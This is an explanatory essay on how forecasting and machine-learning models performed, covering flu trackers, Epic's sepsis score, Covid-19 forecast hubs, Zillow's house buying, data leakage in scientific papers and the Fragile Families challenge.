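ARGO's results come from a backtest by its inventors, who already knew how Google had failed, though they checked that the results held up when they used only the CDC figures available at the time, before later revisions. ARGO's average error was about a third smaller than the naive benchmark's, but the difference was only 0.07 percentage points (0.13 versus 0.20), when about 2% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness. The table also shows that Google Flu Trends was beating the naive benchmark in its last two seasons, just before Google closed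 it.

Simply adding Google's estimates to an autoregression helped little here. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a bigger gain from a model that kept updating its estimate of the relationship between searches and flu. Adding Google's data to that model cut the out-of-sample mean absolute error by 16% to 53%, depending on the length of the training period.

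Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to Google. The CDC revises its figures for weeks as late reports come in, so officials never had the final numbers when they needed them. They therefore compared Google's estimates with the CDC's first published figures. Google still did worse, with an average squared error 2.5 times as large when 2012–13 was left out. They then corrected each estimate using the previous three weeks of CDC and Google data, which cut the average squared error by 44%. For 2012–13 it fell from 5.75 to 0.62. Adding the corrected estimates to a standard statistical model reduced its squared error by about 20% in flu forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Their own nowcasts from search data had no large errors in the severe outbreaks of 2017–18 and 2018–19.

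Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a "recency heuristic", equivalent to the naive benchmark, which predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, against 0.38 for Google. With the CDC's first published figures, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. They argued that simple rules do well in unstable conditions because they have no past patterns to overfit.

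Castle thought the recency rule won because it adapts quickly, not because it is simple. Suppose flu-related visits run at 2% for years and then jump permanently to 4%. A model that has learned an average of 2% will be about two points too low every week until someone updates it, while the recency rule will be two points too low only once. A simple rule that always predicted the long-run average would do as badly as that model, and ARGO adapts even though it is complex. The recency rule also does badly when flu is spreading fast. If the share of visits doubles each week from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%, the rule misses by 1, 2 and 4 points. Ben Taieb and Taylor, in *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, add that one series is too little evidence for a general conclusion about simple rules, and that averaging several models has often worked best for flu.

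### Twitter and the stock market

Researchers at the time tried to predict many things from search and social-media data. In one of the most famous studies, *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (2011), Johan Bollen, Huina Mao and Xiaojun Zeng scored almost ten million tweets from 2008 for moods such as calm and happiness. They reported that the level of calm helped to predict the Dow Jones share index a few days later. A neural network given recent index values and the calm score correctly predicted the direction of the index 87% of the time.

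The test lasted only 15 trading days in December 2008, so 87% means 13 correct days. The same network without Twitter data got 11 right. Bollen and his co-authors tried eight sets of inputs, with scores ranging from 7 to 13. Random guessing would average 7.5 correct days and typically land within two days of that, so two extra correct days for the best of eight versions are weak evidence that Twitter data helped. The winner's curse could easily produce a gap of that size.

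In 2011 a London firm, Derwent Capital Markets, opened a hedge fund that traded on the mood of Twitter users. It closed the fund after about a month, reporting a gain of just under 2%, and turned to selling the mood data to other traders. A month is too short to show whether the method worked. In 2017 Michael Lachanski and Steven Pav tried to replicate the study that had claimed Twitter mood could predict the Dow Jones index, and found no sign that it did so outside the original sample.

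### Scoring the big-data wave

Attention and funding surged, although the 2012 federal money paid for much more than forecasting. Many candidate models also appeared. Yang and colleagues list flu trackers built on Yahoo and Baidu searches, Twitter posts, Wikipedia page views and apps on which people report their own symptoms.

The best-known models fall short at the third step. Google Flu Trends was faster than the CDC, but over its lifetime it was less accurate than simply using the CDC's figure from the previous week as the estimate. Its high early correlation came from a test that did not compare it with a benchmark. The Twitter result did not hold up when re-examined.

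Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that the first two versions of Google Flu Trends became less accurate the longer Google used them. This resembles decay, but the model had no established advantage to lose. Models that combined search data with official figures did have an advantage, and Kandula and Shaman's nowcasts still avoided large errors four years after Google closed its service.

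## Machine learning in hospitals, the pandemic and house buying, 2015–2026

Google Flu Trends published its estimates on a website, and its errors did the public little harm. After Google closed it, organisations began to act directly on forecasts from machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples. Hospitals used these forecasts to choose which patients a nurse should check, and the property company Zillow used them to decide what to pay for thousands of houses.

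### Epic's sepsis score

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites a CDC figure that one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, so hospitals want a warning before doctors are sure.

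In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the patient-record system that more than half of American hospitals use, released a model to predict sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a risk. It gave each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff got an alert when the score reached a set level. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

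The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

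| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alerts covered 18% of stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of cases, so the score had some predictive value, but only 12% of alerts were right. Doctors were already relying on their own judgement, and the model added very little to it. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts.

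Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how Epic defined its target. Epic used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also took antibiotics as an input, so it could be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat, which is a form of data leakage. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that the model's success rate fell from 87% to 63% when testers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan test, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that doesn't help patients.

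Epic replied that hospitals could set a higher alert threshold for doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That would reduce false alarms, but the model would miss even more sepsis cases, and it was already missing two-thirds of them. It would not change the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

### The rebuilt model and TREWS

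Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the regression with boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic also trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital tune it to its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had switched to the updated model. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one scored the same patients in the background. The new version's AUC was higher at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when they used only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

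This is a large improvement, but the alerts remain a burden. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis during their stay. Staff must check 21 to 35 alerts to find one that is followed by sepsis within 12 hours. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), many studies judge such models only patient by patient, which hides how many individual scores are wrong. The new version also can't score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the test at Michigan. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

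The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) has a better record. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed it with nurses and intensive-care doctors, and trained it on five years of data from three hospitals. It accounts for other conditions that can look like sepsis, and in one deployment it waited for a sign of organ trouble before alerting. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* covers 469,419 encounters at five hospitals, where TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

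Those figures aren't directly comparable with Epic's, because a system that alerts only after organ trouble begins has an easier task than one that warns earlier, and the clinicians who confirmed the alerts had already seen them. The evidence on deaths matters more. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study by Adams and colleagues of more than 590,000 encounters, in which the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. But the study did not randomly assign patients to fast or slow responses. Wards that answer alerts quickly may be better staffed or have clearer cases, and their patients might have done better anyway. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of various kinds of alert systems and found a 19% lower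 risk of death where hospitals used them.

### Why a clinical model can get worse after launch

A model is trained on data from certain hospitals in certain years, and patients elsewhere differ. Outside tests of Epic's original sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions at once. Very ill patients without sepsis probably look more like patients with it, so the model had more trouble distinguishing them.

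Even a model that detects an illness equally well everywhere will produce a larger share of false alerts where the illness is rarer. Suppose it catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In the study of Epic's second version, 7.1% of encounters at one health system involved sepsis and 2.2% at another. Per 1,000 patients, the model would raise about 43 correct alerts and 93 false ones at the higher rate, so nearly one alert in three would be right. At the lower rate, it would raise about 13 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about one in eight would be right. Local tuning helps, and the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another.

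Patients also change over time within one hospital. In 2020, wards filled with Covid-19 patients, whose fever and laboured breathing resemble early sepsis. Models trained on records from 2013 to 2015 had no Covid-19 patients in their training data. However, the original Epic model doesn't seem to have got much worse overall. Its AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 in 2023–25, compared with the 0.63 that Michigan had measured on patients from 2018 and 2019, although the two studies defined sepsis differently. It seems more likely that the model was never as good as it first appeared, and that hospitals discovered this late.

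The other cause is a feedback effect that makes a model look worse because it is useful. Suppose that, without early treatment, 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The hospital first runs the model without showing doctors its alerts, then switches the alerts on, and doctors treat all 200 flagged patients early.

| | Silent test | Early treatment prevents half of flagged cases | Early treatment prevents nine in ten |
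|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis among the 200 flagged patients | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Sepsis among the other 800 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of sepsis cases that the model flagged | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| Share of alerts followed by sepsis | 40% | 20% | 4% |

The model makes the same predictions in all three columns, but it looks worse as the treatment becomes more effective. In the last column, 72 people avoided sepsis, and an auditor who looked only at the records would recommend switching the model off. Retraining it on those records could be even worse, because the new version would learn that patients with these warning signs seldom develop sepsis, give them low scores and stop the alerts that had been protecting them.

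A model's alerts can also make it look better than it is. The study of Epic's second version counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other things, a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. A false alarm can prompt a doctor to order both, and a patient whose organs were failing for another reason would then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the new version's measured accuracy, but they think the effect was small because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch. They would have preferred to test both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on them. A hospital could also withhold alerts from a random group of patients and compare the two groups to separate the model's errors from the effects of treatment, but few doctors would be comfortable hiding a warning they believed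 in.

### Covid-19 models for the bedside

The pandemic set off the fastest rush of candidate models so far. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) began a review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, in April 2020 and kept updating it as new models appeared. An early version covered 145 models. According to *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*, the reviewers judged all 50 that predicted how severe a patient's illness would be "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic".

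One of the 50 came from a study of 27 patients, which used a lung-scan scoring system originally meant for bird flu to predict who would die. The study reported an AUC of 0.90, plus or minus 0.03. With so few patients, a standard formula gives a margin of more than 0.1, so the model could have been excellent or fairly ordinary.

In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues reported screening 2,212 studies of machine-learning models for Covid-19 chest scans and finding no models ready for clinical use. So few models from this wave succeeded that there is little basis for judging whether the successful ones lasted.

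### A live contest for epidemic forecasts

Forecasts of the epidemic's course were tested much more strictly. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the Covid-19 Forecast Hub, a live test in which teams submitted forecasts every week. By May 2022, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, more than 90 teams had submitted over 92 million predictions from 110 models. The organisers published the results of poor models along with good ones, which avoided the publication bias that in the 1990s had made neural networks look better than they were.

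Each team had to submit a central forecast and ranges of possible outcomes. The hub scored these with the weighted interval score, which works like a mean absolute error for ranges. It penalises wide ranges and adds a further penalty when the true number falls outside them. The naive benchmark used last week's number as its central forecast.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) analysed the forecasts of deaths in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers forecasts of new cases, and *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* covers the CDC's similar contest for flu. The counts below include the hubs' own combined forecasts, and the last column shows error relative to the naive benchmark, whose error is set at 1.

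| What teams forecast | Models better than the naive benchmark | Error of the hub's combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 18 of 27 | 0.61 |
| Covid-19 cases by state, 2020–21 | 7 of 22 | below 1 |
| Flu hospital admissions, 2021–22 | 6 of 22 | 0.82 |
| Flu hospital admissions, 2022–23 | 12 of 17 | 0.77 |

Covid-19 deaths were easier to predict than cases because reported cases rise a few weeks before deaths do, and nothing reliable gives the same notice of cases. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, after the true number had repeatedly fallen outside its 95% ranges during surges. In its last published set, as the Omicron variant spread, the true number fell outside the range in most places.

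The combined forecast did well for the same reasons as averaging in the M-competitions, because errors partly cancelled and nobody had to pick the best model in advance. Cramer and colleagues found that the combined forecast of deaths was the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and was the only one to beat the naive benchmark in every location. The flu contest shows the danger of relying on one model. MOBS-GLEAM came first in 2022–23 with an error of 0.61, but its error the season before was 1.02, slightly worse than repeating last week's number.

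Averaging forecasts cannot remove errors that the models share. Most models' forecasts were too low while an epidemic was growing and too high while it was shrinking, and the combined forecast had the same errors. Hospitals most need a forecast during a steep rise. In the worst week of the steep rise of flu in November 2022, the combined forecast's 95% ranges for the following week contained the true number in only 29% of states and territories.

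Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, looked at ten flu seasons and found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally beat machine learning in the seasons up to 2019–20, but that difference later disappeared. The CDC's combined forecast ranked near the top every year. Teams that had taken part for longer also tended to be more accurate, perhaps because they learned from their mistakes or because weak teams gave up. These results don't fit the four-step pattern well, because combining forecasts kept its advantage throughout the decade even as the leads of individual models came and went.

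### Epidemic models written by AI

Google returned to epidemic forecasting in 2025 with AI that writes the forecasting programs. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. A search procedure keeps many versions and selects which to develop further. The system can also use ideas from published papers or combine two existing methods.

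For Covid-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season, the system chose a model for each period based on its score over the previous six weeks, then forecast the weeks that followed. Its average error score was 25.9, 11% lower than the 29.1 of the hub's combined forecast. Fourteen of the models it generated beat the combined forecast.

This backtest used the admissions data as they stood in May 2025. Like the CDC's older flu figures, these included later corrections that the hub's teams could not have seen. Suppose a state first reported 60 admissions for a week and later corrected that to 90. The live teams would have forecast from 60, while Google's system would have started from 90. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained Google's forecasts and sorted them by how much the most recent admissions figure before each forecast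 was later revised.

| Later change in the latest figure | Google's error, with the hub's combined forecast at 1 |
|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Google had no advantage where the figures had barely changed. The nine forecasts with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the total gain. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains nearly all of the improvement. The 8% gain where the latest figure changed by only 1–5% is a little harder to explain this way, though earlier figures may have changed too.

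Matching the combined forecast of dozens of expert teams was still impressive. Google then entered the live contest, and the CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google's model among the official contributors. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that Google's forecasts matched or beat the hubs' combined forecasts throughout the 2025–26 season for flu, Covid-19 and RSV, a common lung infection. There was little past RSV data to learn from. By then Google was averaging many machine-written models instead of picking one. Bracher and Funk confirm that it ranked first on the leaderboard for all three diseases.

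The original win was false, but a revised system then won fairly under much stricter conditions. This second win is the clearest case in epidemic forecasting of a new method beating a strong incumbent, but it covers only one season, and earlier winners of the flu contest have ranked lower the following year.

### Zillow buys houses

Zillow, best known for its property website, also ran Zillow Offers, a business that bought, renovated and resold houses. Zillow had to forecast each house's resale price some months ahead to decide how much to pay for it.

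Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. On 2 November it announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get back, and predicted a further loss of $240–265 million in the next quarter. The write-down averages about $31,000 for each house bought in the third quarter. The houses it sold went for about $386,000 on average, so it overpaid by around 8%. Inman (2021) put the division's total third-quarter loss at $422 million.

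Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, blamed the forecasts, saying house prices had been far less predictable than the company expected. Ali Wolf, an economist at the research firm Zonda, similarly said in Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* that "COVID broke our models". That would be distribution shift, since the pandemic had changed what people wanted in a house and how much they would pay.

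Other evidence points to problems with the business itself. Zillow had stopped buying houses in October, two weeks before the closure, and blamed a shortage of workers. Krechevsky (2021), in *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, notes that the division missed its revenue target mainly because the company couldn't renovate and resell houses fast enough. Delays also make forecasting harder, because a house that waits an extra two months for a plumber needs a price forecast two months further ahead. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes Zillow as saying it could make steady profits only at a large scale, which would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile.

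The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) dismissed the labour shortage as an excuse and held that Zillow had misread the market. The size of the write-down supports that, since a shortage of builders doesn't by itself make a house worth 8% less than its buyer paid. But even good forecasts would have led to losses, because owners could refuse any offer that was too low. Suppose the model values two houses at $400,000 each because they look identical in the data. One has a damp cellar and is worth $380,000, while the other has a fine view and is worth $420,000. The model is right on average, but if Zillow offers $400,000 for each, only the owner with the damp cellar accepts, and Zillow loses $20,000.

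This is the winner's curse again, except that here the sellers pick out the forecasts that are too high. A buyer can protect itself by offering less than its estimate, but then it buys fewer houses, and Zillow needed to buy many. The problem is easy to miss while prices are climbing quickly, because a house that cost too much in spring may still sell at a profit in autumn.

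## Data leakage and machine learning in the sciences, 2016–2026

Zillow learned within months that it was paying too much, because it had to sell the houses. Scientists who publish a predictive model seldom find out about their errors this way. The same team usually prepares the data, builds the model and tests it, and journals often don't require the code. As machine learning spread through the sciences, many researchers reported that it outperformed the older statistical methods in their fields. Some of those gains came from data leakage, and others from comparisons with weak baselines.

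### How leakage gets in

Some researchers test a model on the same data they used to build it. That measures how well the model fits the past, and the 61-weight airline network showed that a close fit can be a poor guide to forecasting accuracy. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan keep Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a list of reviews that have found leakage. Its oldest entry is a 2001 review of 15 studies on family relations, none of which had a separate test set.

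A team can also contaminate its test data by preparing all the data before setting some aside for testing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. To give the model more examples, an analyst copies each of those 50 records twenty times, then picks a random fifth of all the records for testing. Nearly every sick patient in the test now has copies in the training data, so the model can score well by recognising those patients. Choosing a model's inputs using the full data causes a similar problem. A 2022 review of 41 genomics studies found this error in 23.

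Leakage can occur when an input is a proxy for the outcome being predicted. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Epic's first sepsis score had a similar flaw because it used antibiotics as an input.

When data run over time, the test cases should come after the training cases. Analysts who shuffle the years together let a model learn from 1995 and then "predict" 1990. Such predictions can be very easy, since a country at war in 1989 and 1991 was probably at war in 1990. A 2018 review found timing errors in 11 of 58 software-engineering studies.

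Leakage can also occur when related records appear in both the training and test data. One study claimed to predict gene mutations from images of patients' tissue, but its training and test data included images from the same patients. The test therefore did not show how well the model would work on new patients, which was the point of the study.

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024 their list had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers. These included 156 of the 171 papers in a review of legal research and 16 of the 62 in a review of Covid-19 chest scans. The true number is probably higher, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. The list doesn't show how much each error mattered, or how common leakage is across science, since a review that found no errors would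 not be on it.

### Civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed research on predicting civil wars to find out how much leakage can matter. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to study why these wars start, with inputs such as national income. From 2016, several teams reported that more complex methods predicted wars much better. These methods included random forests, which average many decision trees built on random parts of the data, and AdaBoost, a form of boosted trees.

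Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers that predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12, all published in leading journals, claimed that complex models beat logistic regression, and only those four had leakage. The table uses figures from an earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). The scores are AUCs, except in the last row, which shows the share of correct predictions.

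| Study | Complex model, as published | Best logistic regression, as published | Complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and others, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang, 2019 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and others, 2019 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

In the Muchlinski study, more than 95% of the values in the test data were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no values there. The researchers filled the gaps with a program that estimates plausible values, but they ran it on the training and test data together and let it use the column that recorded war or peace. The filled-in values therefore contained information about the outcome the models were supposed to predict. For farm exports as a share of the economy, the real figures for war and peace overlapped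 a lot, but the filled-in figures formed two separate groups. The error helped the random forest more than logistic regression, because a random forest can learn that a narrow band of values means peace, while logistic regression can only treat a higher value as raising or lowering the risk. Two published critiques missed the problem, and it remained in the revised code.

Colaresi and Mahmood, and Wang, reused the filled-in data. Kaufman's team made a different mistake by including inputs that recorded the wars themselves, such as another list's count of ongoing civil wars. The team also compared its models with a benchmark that always predicted peace, which was right 86.1% of the time. A benchmark that repeated the previous year's outcome was right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

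These apparent wins were false, so there was no real advantage to lose over time. However, the correction doesn't prove that machine learning can't help forecast wars. Even after the correction, the Muchlinski test data were mostly missing values, so the new scores of 0.64 and 0.68 are weak evidence of how predictable wars are. Wars are also rare, which makes scores uncertain. Another of the 12 papers reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test with only 11 new wars, and the margin of error ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Nine of the 12 papers gave no margin of error when they compared models.

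Nobody could have caught the four errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leakage when they publish a model. *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it* (Lyon, 2024) describes 32 practices recommended by a team of 19 researchers. Such checklists should catch honest mistakes, but outsiders still need the code and data to verify the answers.

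### Earthquake aftershocks

In 2018, researchers at Harvard and Google published a neural network in *Nature* that predicted where aftershocks would strike. They divided the area around each large earthquake into cells and gave the network 12 numbers per cell describing how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock. The network's AUC was 0.85, against 0.58 for a standard measure called Coulomb stress. *Nature*'s news service reported that AI "nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks".

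The network had 13,451 parameters. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched its AUC with a logistic regression that had two parameters and one input, the sum of the sizes of the stress changes. They then replaced stress with two quantities that seismologists can measure more directly, and the AUC rose slightly to 0.86:

log-odds of an aftershock = 10.18 − 2.32 × log₁₀(distance) + 1.16 × log₁₀(slip)

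Distance is how far the cell is from the break in the rock, and slip is how far the two sides moved on average, both in metres. With a slip of one metre, the formula gives a 71% chance of aftershocks for a cell 10 km away and 20% for one 100 km away. These figures are much higher than the true chances because the training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks. Only about 5% of the cells that either model flagged had aftershocks. Still, the formula ranks the cells as well as the network does, mainly because, as was long known, aftershocks cluster near the break.

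*Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) argues that aftershock prediction never needed deep learning (neural networks with many layers), which works best on images and other raw data. The network used for it had only 12 inputs, and six of those were the negatives of the other six.

Brendan Meade, one of the network's developers, replied that the close match with a simpler model was a core result of the original paper. According to the paper's abstract, three simple stress measures each explain more than 98% of the variation in the network's predictions. Meade's point was fair, because using a complex model to find a simple rule is good science. But Mignan and Broccardo point out that the same group had already reported AUCs of about 0.85 for such measures in 2017. The network therefore outperformed Coulomb stress but did not improve on the best method available.

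Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, noticed that the network scored higher on its test data than on its training data and took this as a sign of leakage, according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). The researchers said his concerns had no scientific basis, and *Nature* declined to publish a correction. Leakage probably doesn't explain the score of 0.85, because a model with only two parameters, which can memorise almost nothing, scored the same.

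*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) reported a similar result for forecasts of the weekly number of earthquakes in each area. The neural network beat a linear model, but its lead disappeared when the researchers gave the linear model a separate starting level for each area.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

The sociologist Matthew Salganik, with Lundberg and other colleagues, designed a contest that made most kinds of leakage very difficult. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) describes the contest, which used data from a study that had followed thousands of American children since their birth around 2000. Contestants received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the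 family had been evicted. The organisers released the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for scoring.

They scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect one. The best of 160 teams reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

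The benchmark was a regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better, and many were worse. Almost all the teams predicted poorly for the same children, and their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, so averaging them helped little.

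### Poor methods or unpredictable lives?

A weak result like this could mean that the contestants lacked the right method, or that nobody could have done much better with those data. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, separate the two with a standard formula:

expected squared error = spread of outcomes among people with identical records + (their average outcome − the prediction)²

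Suppose ten children have identical records at age 9, and at age 15 half of them have a grade average of 2 and half have 3. The best possible prediction for each child is 2.5, which has an average squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts 2.8 has an error of 0.34. Better methods can remove the extra 0.09, but only more information about the children can reduce the 0.25.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to see where the spread comes from. The best model had predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered once his mother noticed. Another child's father had died. The move and the death both came after age nine, so no survey up to that age could have recorded them.

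Yan and Rahal (2024) point out in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that whether an outcome is predictable always depends on the information available. Someone with data on Charles at 14 might have predicted his grades well.

The challenge covered only six outcomes, and its organisers might have picked unusually hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, tested 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. They chose the winning models on one part of the data and scored them on another, so that picking the best of many models would not inflate the scores. The median R² was 0.03. A regression with a single variable did almost as well, with a median gap of 0.01, and it beat the winning model on 31% of outcomes.

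Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as height, household income and whether the parents were married. On height, complex models did no better than a regression that used the child's sex and height percentile at age nine, as both had an R² of 0.62. The complex models had seemed to do especially well when compared with a regression that used only sex, which had an R² of 0.33.

Cantrell and colleagues had data on only 2,121 families and did not test the newest methods. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest with far more data, in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–23. Some models used a detailed survey of about 1,400 people, and others used government registers covering about six million. The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that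 happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on age, education and family situation | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Regression on whether and when people said they wanted a child | 0.64 | no such data |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The first row makes the best models look better than they were, because that regression counted a birth as predicted only if it put the chance above 50%, a high bar when 15% to 22% of people have a child. Several teams tuned their cut-off to raise their F1. The second row is a stronger comparison, and only 38% of the survey models beat it. The two columns aren't directly comparable, since births were more common in the survey, but the survey model also made smaller errors on the same people. Asking people about their plans helped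 prediction more than having records on millions of others. A language model and another large network trained on the registers both scored 0.57, slightly below the best model, which used decision trees.

Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling on predictive accuracy by simulating people whose plans never changed, so that only chance in conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception could make a prediction wrong. The best models fell well short of that ceiling, so biological chance explains only part of their errors. But real couples separate, lose jobs and change their minds, so the true ceiling is probably lower. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap better data could close.

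### What a weak prediction is worth

In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the best Fragile Families models as "only slightly better than a coin flip". Collins (2026), in *Narayanan and Kapoor's AI Snake Oil*, thinks they dismiss predictive models too broadly. An R² of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 between predictions and outcomes. If a school selected 10% of its students for extra help, choosing at random would find 10% of those who will struggle most, while a model that accurate would find nearly 30%.

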